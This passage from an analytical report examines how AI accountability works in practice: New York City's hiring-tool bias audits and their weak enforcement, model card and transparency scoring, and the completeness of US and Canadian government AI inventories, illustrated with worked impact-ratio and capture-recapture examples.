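*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. They described a law that left its main terms, such as "independent auditor", so vague that auditors, vendors and employers settled the meanings among themselves. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity would predict something close to this, although here it happened within months, before any court had ruled. The auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, since vendors often hold it.

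In the same interviews, some auditors told Wright and colleagues they believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the usual rule of thumb for discrimination. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, so their impression of the market should be treated with some caution. But they are among the few people who see the unpublished results, and their reports of unposted audits concern their own clients.

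An employer whose audit shows poor results has a strong reason to withhold it. Publishing gives federal investigators and rejected applicants' lawyers evidence that they would otherwise struggle to obtain, and federal law offers no protection in return for disclosure. Withholding carries a smaller risk, a fine from a city that has seldom enforced the law. At least one employer posted an audit with low figures for two groups and later removed it. Wright and colleagues asked why but got no reply, so the reason is unknown, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

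### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group*

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The second group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the first group's, or 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", which is a reason to investigate but not proof. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule but requires the same calculation, so employers now hope for a ratio above 0.80.

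This tool's ratio of 0.84 is above the threshold. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their group, and the tool selected none of them. The auditor must report how many such people there were but leaves them out of the ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much difference such people could make by assigning all of them to one group. That group's selection rate would be lowest if the tool rejected them all and highest if it selected them all.

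| Assumption about the 20 applicants | First group | Second group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 in 100 | 42 in 100 | 0.84 |
| All rejected, all from the second group | 50 in 100 | 42 in 120 | 0.70 |
| All rejected, ten from each group | 50 in 110 | 42 in 110 | 0.84 |
| All selected, all from the second group | 50 in 100 | 62 in 120 | 1.03 |

The published ratio of 0.84 is therefore compatible with anything from a clear warning to a slight advantage for the second group. Adding six rejected applicants to the second group would be enough to lower its rate to 42 in 106 and the ratio to 0.79, below the line.

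The 0.70 is an extreme case, because people who leave a form blank rarely all belong to one group. But they may well differ from those who fill it in. For example, an applicant who expects discrimination has a reason not to state her race.

Tools that score applicants instead of selecting them raise another difficulty, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and few employers use the median to decide anything. If 200 men and 200 women apply to the freight company, and 105 men and 95 women are in the top half of the ranking, the rates are 52.5 and 47.5 percent. An auditor following the city's rules could publish the resulting ratio of 0.90. But the recruiters read only the top 20 résumés. If those belong to 14 men and 6 women, the rates that matter are 7 and 3 percent, and the ratio is 0.43.

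### Reading 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey had reported that over 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although much of it may fall outside the law.

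About 53 percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only 9 such ratios among 386. Both results can be true because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, one for each group and combination of groups. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2 percent of ratios were low and fell at random, almost half of all reports of that length would contain at least one. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise that 98 percent of its ratios are at least 0.80 even if half of its audits showed a warning sign.

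All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Small groups often had no ratio, because the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

About 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the extreme assumption from the table above, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants were distributed like the others, the figure was 28 percent. The gap between the two figures shows how much the ratios depend on people the audits leave out. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

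Other omissions clearly broke the law, which requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool. No such date appeared in 86 percent of the audits. In 62 percent, readers couldn't tell which jobs the tool was used for, though the law does not explicitly require employers to disclose this. The law also requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some employers overwrote the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

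An auditor may use invented data, known as test data, if an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation, and about 16 percent of the reports did. Some audits used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so the results tend to look fair even though the tool didn't produce any of the scores. This practice closely fits the definition of compliance theater. One audit based entirely on test data included a dashboard that could rate results green, yellow or red, and it rated them all green.

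Some audits were probably copies. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in reports that different employers had posted, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, mostly for tools from the vendor HireVue. They call these "silent duplicates". Copying isn't necessarily misconduct, since the city lets employers pool their data and share an audit. But a job seeker who opens JetBlue's audit will assume it describes JetBlue's hiring, and often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from JetBlue.

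Pooling results across positions can also hide real differences. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the assessment vendor pymetrics, argues that researchers should analyze each position separately. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

*Applied and Filtered* found a less extreme case at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered there and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An analysis of each stage found five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. The study concludes that an audit under New York's law would have cleared the system. That is a little unfair, because New York's auditors examine whom the tool selects, not who is eventually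 hired. But they could still miss the same problem if they pooled jobs at every salary.

Gerchick and one of her five coauthors work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring tools. The team published its data and code, so readers can check the counts. The sample contains only audits that employers or vendors chose to post. If companies hide their worst results, as auditors say some do, tools without published audits may be worse than those in the sample.

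### State auditors check the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of New York City's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

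The 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had posted audits. An employer that had ignored the law completely could not have been on those lists, so the 17 potential violations among the 32 companies are weak evidence about the rest of the city, where compliance could be much worse.

Enforcement depended mostly on complaints, but the complaint system barely functioned. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. The department received two complaints about these tools in two years, Hoodline (2026) reported.

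The city department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when it judged these companies. It had some excuse, as it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025). Mayuga told the city council that the department's approach was "education-first" and that it had not received many complaints. A small number of complaints is not evidence that employers are behaving well when most callers can't get through.

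This is policy-practice decoupling inside the regulator. The city had an enforcement procedure, a reviewer's workbook and a record of 32 completed reviews, but the problem emerged only when state auditors read the same documents more carefully. The engineering colleges' repeat measurements exposed a similar problem in Gujarat. Unlike the colleges, which took their own measurements, the auditors didn't test the tools. They found the 17 potential violations mainly in paperwork, so better enforcement of the law could still leave biased tools in use.

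The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely, and hold interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to search for violations beyond those in complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt describe this in detail, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and conducted every audit in which Gerchick and colleagues found silent duplicates.

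### Enforcement since the state's audit

The department has since become much more aggressive in general. A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over early in 2026. In May he told the city council that the department's authorized staff had reached 561, its highest ever (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed settlements and lawsuits involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and a used-car dealer, but none involving Local Law 144.

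WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If the researchers get access to employers' hiring data, they could learn more about discrimination than anyone has from the published audits.

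Even without much enforcement, the prospect of an audit changed what some employers did, so the law is not pure theater. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers that had stopped using the tools, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for its New York jobs. It is unclear whether applicants benefited. The people who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

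According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows New York's framework but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias when they decide discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas New York's law made testing risky. As with the grievance procedures that Edelman studied, the effect will depend largely on whether judges ask about the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of what their documentation says.

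### Model cards and transparency scores

Developers of AI models publish much more documentation than employers do, mostly without being legally required to. The largest study of this documentation, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It analyzed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in late 2022. Fewer than half the models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. Developers usually filled in the section on training. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A buyer worried about safety would need the last two most.

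Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards. Documentation apparently attracts users, as certificates attract customers. The study didn't measure whether anyone used the models more safely.

Later research suggests that cards lose content as developers copy and modify one another's models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the lineage of about 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that the cards of derived models tended to be shorter than those of the models they came from and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A shorter card can be adequate if it links to a good original. But modifying a model can weaken its safeguards, and an automatically filled template won't show that unless someone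 has tested the new version.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI companies out of 100 on whether they disclose things such as their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored much lower in the second, but the researchers had also revised their questions and added companies, so the lower average does not mean that every company became more secretive.

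*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), published in the same month, rated xAI very differently. It used language models to find and grade the documents of 50 AI models, giving nearly half the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI was among the highest scorers, with about 80 percent of the expected content. Most developers scored below 60 percent, and the largest gaps were in deceptive behavior, fabricated answers and child safety.

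A company can therefore rank near the bottom of one index and near the top of another in the same month. Both results may be correct, because one index measures openness about the whole business and the other mainly measures whether certain topics appear in the documentation. Neither measures safety, so a company could do well on both by publishing a full account of a dangerous model, and would score close to zero if it built a safe model but wrote nothing about it.

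*Atlas* graded all 50 models for less than $3. At that price, a regulator could check every model card on the market each week, and developers could check their own before publishing. The low price worries me more than it reassures me, because a developer can have a language model rewrite a card until it gets full marks without running any new tests.

### What a careful reader can catch

Readers can often find omissions by reading a document, and copied text by comparing documents side by side. A customer might notice in the same way that two vendors have the same SOC 2 report. Readers can also check the arithmetic. In some of the New York audits, the published selection rate didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, although both figures were in the same table. Once a company has published a document, outsiders can make these checks without its cooperation.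 They still need a rule about what the document must contain and, in New York's case, a way to tell which companies are required to publish one.

A complete, original and accurate document can still describe a bad system. A tool that shortlisted applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large sample, but it would be useless for hiring. Conversely, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 for a tool that does no worse than the recruiters it replaced. To distinguish these cases, someone has to examine whom the tool rejects and how well the people it selects do the job.

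Gerchick and colleagues recommend that published audits explain who at the company reviewed the results and how the company makes decisions about bias, including any updates it made because of the audit. An employer that had published four annual audits with the same low ratio would then have to state what it did about the first three, though a reader still couldn't tell from this whether the tool was fair.

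## Comparisons of AI inventories with the systems in use

The published audits in New York cover only the tools that employers admit to using. The freight company's governance program has a similar limit, because classification, assessment, approval and the year-end audit all start from the AI inventory, and a system missing from the inventory goes through none of them. To count the missing systems, a researcher needs the inventory and some independent knowledge of what the organization runs, and companies rarely release either. Several governments publish their inventories, which auditors and reporters can compare with contracts, interviews and earlier versions, so most of the published evidence comes from the public sector.

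Like a large company, a large federal department has many units that buy software separately. Its own officials also decide how risky each system is, and a lower risk rating means less work for them. But a federal agency doesn't need a tidy inventory to win customers, and it has to publish what it has. A company can keep its inventory private, which gives it less reason to polish the entries for outsiders but also means no reporter will notice an omission. Companies probably make the same kinds of errors as agencies, though perhaps at very different rates.

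### Incomplete entries and a growing count

A 2020 executive order required US agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the early results at 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only about 200 of these were in operation. Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive, and the other 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Some agencies had not stated how far along a project was, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

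GAO mainly checked the inventory entries against the instructions for filling them in. This method can detect incomplete entries, but not systems that were never listed. The figure of 15 out of 20 is therefore good evidence of careless record-keeping but weak evidence about how many systems the agencies had left out.

The 2025 inventory is much larger. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts it at 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of those. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting.

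According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, part of the 70 percent growth came from better reporting. NASA's disclosed uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounted for more than a quarter of the government's increase, although its spokeswoman said that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects that it previously left out. Government Executive calculates growth of 105 percent because it starts from a lower total for 2024. A company's inventory may likewise double in a year because the company bought more AI, or only because it asked more people about their use.

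### How a system becomes high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the current rules in an April 2025 memo. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Some uses, such as biometric identification and decisions about federal jobs, are presumed high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition. In 2025, agencies classified 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not."

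The phrase "principal basis" creates the same difficulty as "preparatory" work in the EU's AI Act. Most AI systems inform a person who then decides, so almost any agency can argue that its system isn't the principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

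Honest officials also read "principal basis" differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) exempted systems whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, classed similar systems as high-impact. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact. A questionable label is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that anyone meant to avoid the rules.

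Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight that had not been flagged gained one. Most flagged systems kept their label, which is evidence against wholesale evasion, but downgrades outnumbered upgrades by four to one. Some downgrades may be due only to the new wording, because the previous rules also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings could match systems only by agency and name, so the comparison omits renamed systems.

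A case at the Department of Health and Human Services shows how hard it is to judge a downgrade from outside. The department receives hundreds of notices a day about the safety of children it has released from its care. In 2024, it listed an AI system that would review the notices and recommend which to handle first. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found a very similar entry in 2025 that mentioned extracting data and checking that forms were complete, but not setting priorities. The department rated this system not high-impact. The downgrade was justified if the department had removed the ranking function, but if it had only rewritten the description, a bad ranking could still delay help for a child in danger. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

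### The deadline of April 3, 2026

OMB gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to their high-impact systems or stop using those systems. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has agencies report on these practices in nine fields, seven of which are multiple-choice. One field records whether the agency tested the system before deployment, but no field records the result, so an agency could truthfully answer yes after a test that went badly.

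These fields apply only to systems that are both high-impact and fully deployed. An agency with unfinished work could complete it or switch the system off, but it could also spend a few seconds changing the system's impact label or deployment status in a spreadsheet.

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information, including uses whose safeguards agencies described as still in progress. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

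Reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared new inventories with old ones for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Several of the changes they found could be innocent or strategic.

| Change around the deadline | Innocent explanation | Strategic explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Energy Department relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | An office assistant seldom decides anything about a person, so the first label was too cautious | The new label removed duties that the department had not met | A record of what employees use the tools for |
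| The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabeled a records management system | Organizing files has little effect on anyone's rights | As for the Energy Department | The written reasoning for both labels |
| VA moved four systems from deployed to pre-deployment or retired | It stopped using systems that fell short, as the rule intended | Employees went on using them under another status | Usage logs from after April 3 |
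| NASA and the State Department left some safeguards unfinished or blank | They reported the true state of the work | They hoped that nobody would enforce the deadline | Completion dates, and whether the systems kept running |

The Energy Department's change was probably correct. OMB's guidance lists 20 everyday uses that agencies may report collectively, including drafting documents and summarizing reports, which are the main uses of Copilot. The timing looks suspicious, but the deadline may also have prompted officials to reread a definition they had applied carelessly. The department did not respond to FedScoop, so nobody outside it knows whether employees at the laboratory also use the tools for decisions about people.

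VA's four systems look minor beside the 90 deployed high-impact uses for which it filled in all nine fields, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. An agency trying to evade the rule would have moved more than four. The rule was also meant to get agencies to withdraw systems that hadn't met the requirements. If VA's staff really stopped using the four systems, the rule would count under the working test as a control that changed a decision.

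Blank and unfinished fields are harder to interpret. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. An "in progress" entry is more useful to a reader than a false "yes", but after OMB's April 3 deadline it could also amount to an admission that the agency was running a system it should have stopped. The deadline therefore put pressure on agencies that reported honestly, while officials who ticked "yes" on thin evidence attracted no attention.

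The Energy Department also waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool needed neither the review nor the waiver. The department seems more likely to have issued the waiver out of confusion than as a strategy.

### Homeland Security's later changes

The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline and posted its update in July. In January, it had listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. Agents had been using it since May 2025, although ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

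FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. The department had generally filled in the missing safeguards, but some of its other changes are hard to explain innocently. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously entered. The new label meant it no longer had to report those safeguards. But if the safeguards existed in January, the agency gained only a shorter entry by deleting the information, and readers lost the only evidence of them.

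ICE moved its license plate reader back to "pilot" status, though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration. ICE may have cut the program back to a small trial, and the number of plates it scanned each month before and after the change would show whether it did.

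Other changes went in the opposite direction. The Transportation Security Administration labeled one of its screening tools high-impact and described the safeguards. ICE retired two high-impact systems. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The other was an AI résumé screener that ICE began using in January while still testing it. FedScoop doesn't report why ICE dropped either system, so the rules may not have been the reason. Still, retiring a system changes the risk to applicants and immigrants, which filling in an inventory field does not do.

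The update also exposed errors about which systems were in use. In January, ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July entry gives a start date of June 2025. The Coast Guard had described a tool for spotting people in distress at sea as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. Both tools were already in the inventory, so a check only for missing systems would not have caught these errors.

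### A wider exemption for hiring tools

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic, and then adopts the result, has supplied the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating all AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally positive but worried that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job without any of the required safeguards.

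The freight company's ranker shows where OPM's reasoning could go wrong. The recruiters may well supply their own justification for the people they interview. But nobody opens the résumés of applicants outside the top 20, so the ranking is the only basis for the decision about them. An agency that followed OPM's reasoning strictly would have to class the tool as high-impact. An agency that remembered only the memo's general conclusion would not, and its inventory entry would look the same as that of an agency with careful reviewers.

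### Two unlisted fraud systems

The most closely examined case of systems missing from an inventory is at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies and guarantees their loans. In 2021, it adopted a machine learning model to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. It then published no inventory for the next three reporting years because officials believed they had no AI to report. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, explains that they believed this because they had not asked anyone outside the office of the chief information officer.

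The agency then set up a central form for the whole organization. By 2024, it had an internal list of 21 AI uses at various stages, and it promised on its website to publish an inventory by December of that year. It missed that deadline, and officials could not tell GAO why because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven early-stage projects.

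Six months later, the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found another omission. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inventory did not include a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. Managers said the system wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag borrowers' loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The agency accepted all six recommendations, including a process for collecting information on every use of AI.

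GAO's account does not suggest that the agency hid its first fraud model. The agency asked its technology office, which seems sensible but can miss systems that a lending office buys or builds itself. The second omission is harder to excuse, because the agency already had an organization-wide form and GAO had been examining its inventory since 2024. In both cases, asking the anti-fraud staff would have revealed more than rereading the inventory.

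Two omissions at one agency don't show how common such omissions are. No public study has taken a random sample of federal offices, found all the AI in use there and checked it against the inventory.

### Canada's register of 409 systems

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organizations. The Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and, as with New York's hiring law, a reader can't tell which of those missing from the register had nothing to report. OMB addresses this problem with a simple rule that a US agency using no AI must post a notice saying so.

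The register's fields include a system's name, purpose, users, developer, data sources and expected results. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees. Departments describe technical capabilities and time savings in some detail, but they rarely explain how they train employees to interpret a system's output, what kinds of errors the system makes or how much freedom employees have to overrule it. About a quarter of the entries don't specify the system's data.

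The gaps matter most for systems that affect people directly. Canada's border agency flags high-risk travelers with a name-matching tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers treat a match, such as whether they take it as a hint or as an order to search someone. The difference matters to travelers with common names, who could be matched by mistake.

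Das and colleagues also searched the register for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa applications and that immigration lawyers and researchers have criticized. They found no system of that name, but acknowledge that the department may have listed it under a different one. A rejected applicant would still be unable to find it. Searching a register for a system known from other sources is the simplest way to check whether the register is complete.

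The paper concludes that AI registers risk becoming "a performative compliance exercise". The warning is fair, but the evidence concerns only the descriptions in the register. A department may train its officers well without mentioning it, especially if nobody asked. US agencies report on training for high-impact systems because OMB gave them a field for it. Canada could fix much of the problem by adding fields for training, known errors and appeals, though officials could still give vague answers.

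### Why company inventories are incomplete

Companies usually add to their AI inventories through intake forms, which people fill in when they buy or build something new, but a lot of AI enters the company in other ways.

Vendors add AI to software that companies already own. Suppose the freight company bought a scheduling program in 2022, and in 2026 the vendor's regular update adds a feature that predicts which drivers are likely to quit. The update requires no new contract, so the purchasing department has nothing to review, and the manager who notices the feature may not think of it as a new AI system. OMB tells agencies to include AI inside other systems and to list a use if they are unsure. But it concedes that reporting every use of off-the-shelf AI separately would be "impracticable", so it allows collective reporting of the 20 everyday uses. A company can reduce the problem if its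 contracts require vendors to announce new AI features and someone reads the announcements.

Employees also bring their own tools. A free chatbot account generates no invoice, and one used on a personal phone leaves no trace on the company's network. An employee gains little by reporting such a tool, because the likely results are a questionnaire, a delay or a ban. Companies with strict approval rules may therefore have the least accurate inventories, even though their policies look the most careful.

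Another reason AI agents are difficult to list is that employees can build them inside approved tools. A dispatcher can use an approved assistant to set up an agent that reads customers' emails and rebooks deliveries. This takes minutes and requires no purchase. The agent may act under the dispatcher's own login, in which case the company's logs record its actions as the dispatcher's. The inventory contains one entry for the assistant, approved for drafting text. Ten employees could build ten agents with very different powers, all under that entry.

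OMB counts uses rather than products because the same assistant can summarize a report in one office and screen job applicants in another. A list of products is easier to keep up to date, but it doesn't show what people use each product for. Brookings found that federal agencies were inconsistent about what they counted, with some listing ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times, and others not listing them at all.

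### Estimating the number of unlisted tools

A company can estimate how many tools its inventory has missed by comparing two records kept for other purposes. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the freight company finds 120 AI tools in its expense records and 150 in its network logs, and 60 of them appear in both. The estimated total is

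*tools in the first record × tools in the second record ÷ tools in both = 120 × 150 ÷ 60 = 300*

The expense records contain 60 of the 150 tools in the network logs, or 40 percent. If they also contain 40 percent of all the tools in the company, then the 120 tools they list imply a total of 300. Together the two records list 210 different tools, so about 90 more appear in neither. If the company's inventory lists 90 tools, all still in use, it covers about 30 percent of the total.

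The calculation assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that a tool in the expense records is as likely as any other tool to appear in the network logs. If the records are not independent, the same overlap of 60 can come from a very different total.

| True number of tools | Expected overlap if the records were independent | Actual overlap | Estimate | True coverage of the inventory |
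|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45 | 60 | 300, too low | 22.5% |
| 300 | 60 | 60 | 300, correct | 30% |
| 240 | 75 | 60 | 300, too high | 37.5% |

The first row is probably the most realistic. A popular tool with many paying users is likely to appear in both records, while a free chatbot on someone's phone can't appear in either. Both make the overlap too large relative to the true number of tools, so the estimate is too low and the inventory looks more complete than it is.

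The estimate can also be too high. If employees mostly use paid tools at home and free ones in the office, few tools will appear in both records. The analyst may also fail to match records of the same tool, because an invoice may name a parent company while the network log shows a web address. If the analyst misses ten such matches, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 360. Chance alone would put the total roughly between 260 and 340, so a failed assumption can easily cause a larger error than chance.

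The company has already seen 210 different tools, so an inventory of 90 can cover at most 43 percent of them, even if the independence assumption is wrong. A manager who doubts the estimate of 300 still has to explain why at least 120 known tools are missing from the inventory.

Coverage is also a poor target for a governance team, because the team could raise it quickly by registering grammar checkers. A missing résumé ranker matters far more than 50 missing grammar checkers, so the team should first sort the unlisted tools by what people use them for. Expense records and network logs don't contain that information.

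A company can estimate how much of its AI use the inventory covers by visiting a random sample of teams, provided that it promises not to punish anyone for what the visitors find. If they find 40 tools in use and the inventory lists 12 of them, coverage is about 30 percent, and the company also learns what its employees are doing with the other 28.

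## Interviews and surveys inside companies

Someone visiting a company might find 40 AI tools in use and only 12 in its inventory, but still not know why nobody registered the other 28 or how carefully the 12 were described. Researchers have tried to answer questions like these mostly by interviewing the people who build AI systems and do the compliance work, while consulting firms more often survey the executives in charge.

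### A review of 161 studies

Companies use the term "responsible AI" for their work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of how people in companies do this work. The team started with 45 papers it already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until no new papers turned up.

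Most of these studies depend on what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues left out papers that tested a tool without studying the people who use it, so more experiments on responsible AI exist than are counted here. Still, these studies provide much better evidence of why a team skips a bias test than of whether the test would have protected anyone.

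According to the review, the work has become more professional. In the earlier studies, fairness testing depended on individual enthusiasts. Developers came across biases by accident or started an informal check after talking to a colleague. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with specialist jobs, regular testing procedures, in-house tools and oversight committees. But the earlier and later studies mostly covered different people at different companies, and companies with good programs may be more willing to let researchers in. Emmanuelle Vaast partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in AI had come to take its ethics more seriously.

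Support for responsible AI work has not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give it lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 report that the people doing it lack expertise or training. These are counts of papers, not companies. Practitioners describe small teams that have to fit their evaluations into the timelines and budgets of the people developing the models or product features. Some said they had run only superficial bias checks for this reason and could have gone deeper with more time. Boards that review algorithms are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process. The freight company's committee of five, which met after the contract was signed, would fit this description.

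A few studies from 2020 to 2022 looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This is policy-practice decoupling in fields that include human resources, where the résumé ranker also belongs, though the evidence is limited and getting old.

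Regulation also helps the people who want real tests. Practitioners told researchers that they cite legal risk when they ask for staff and money, and that this can work even before a law takes effect. A rule that mostly requires paperwork may therefore still lead companies to fund some testing. The EU's decision to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI systems has presumably weakened the legal-risk argument for now.

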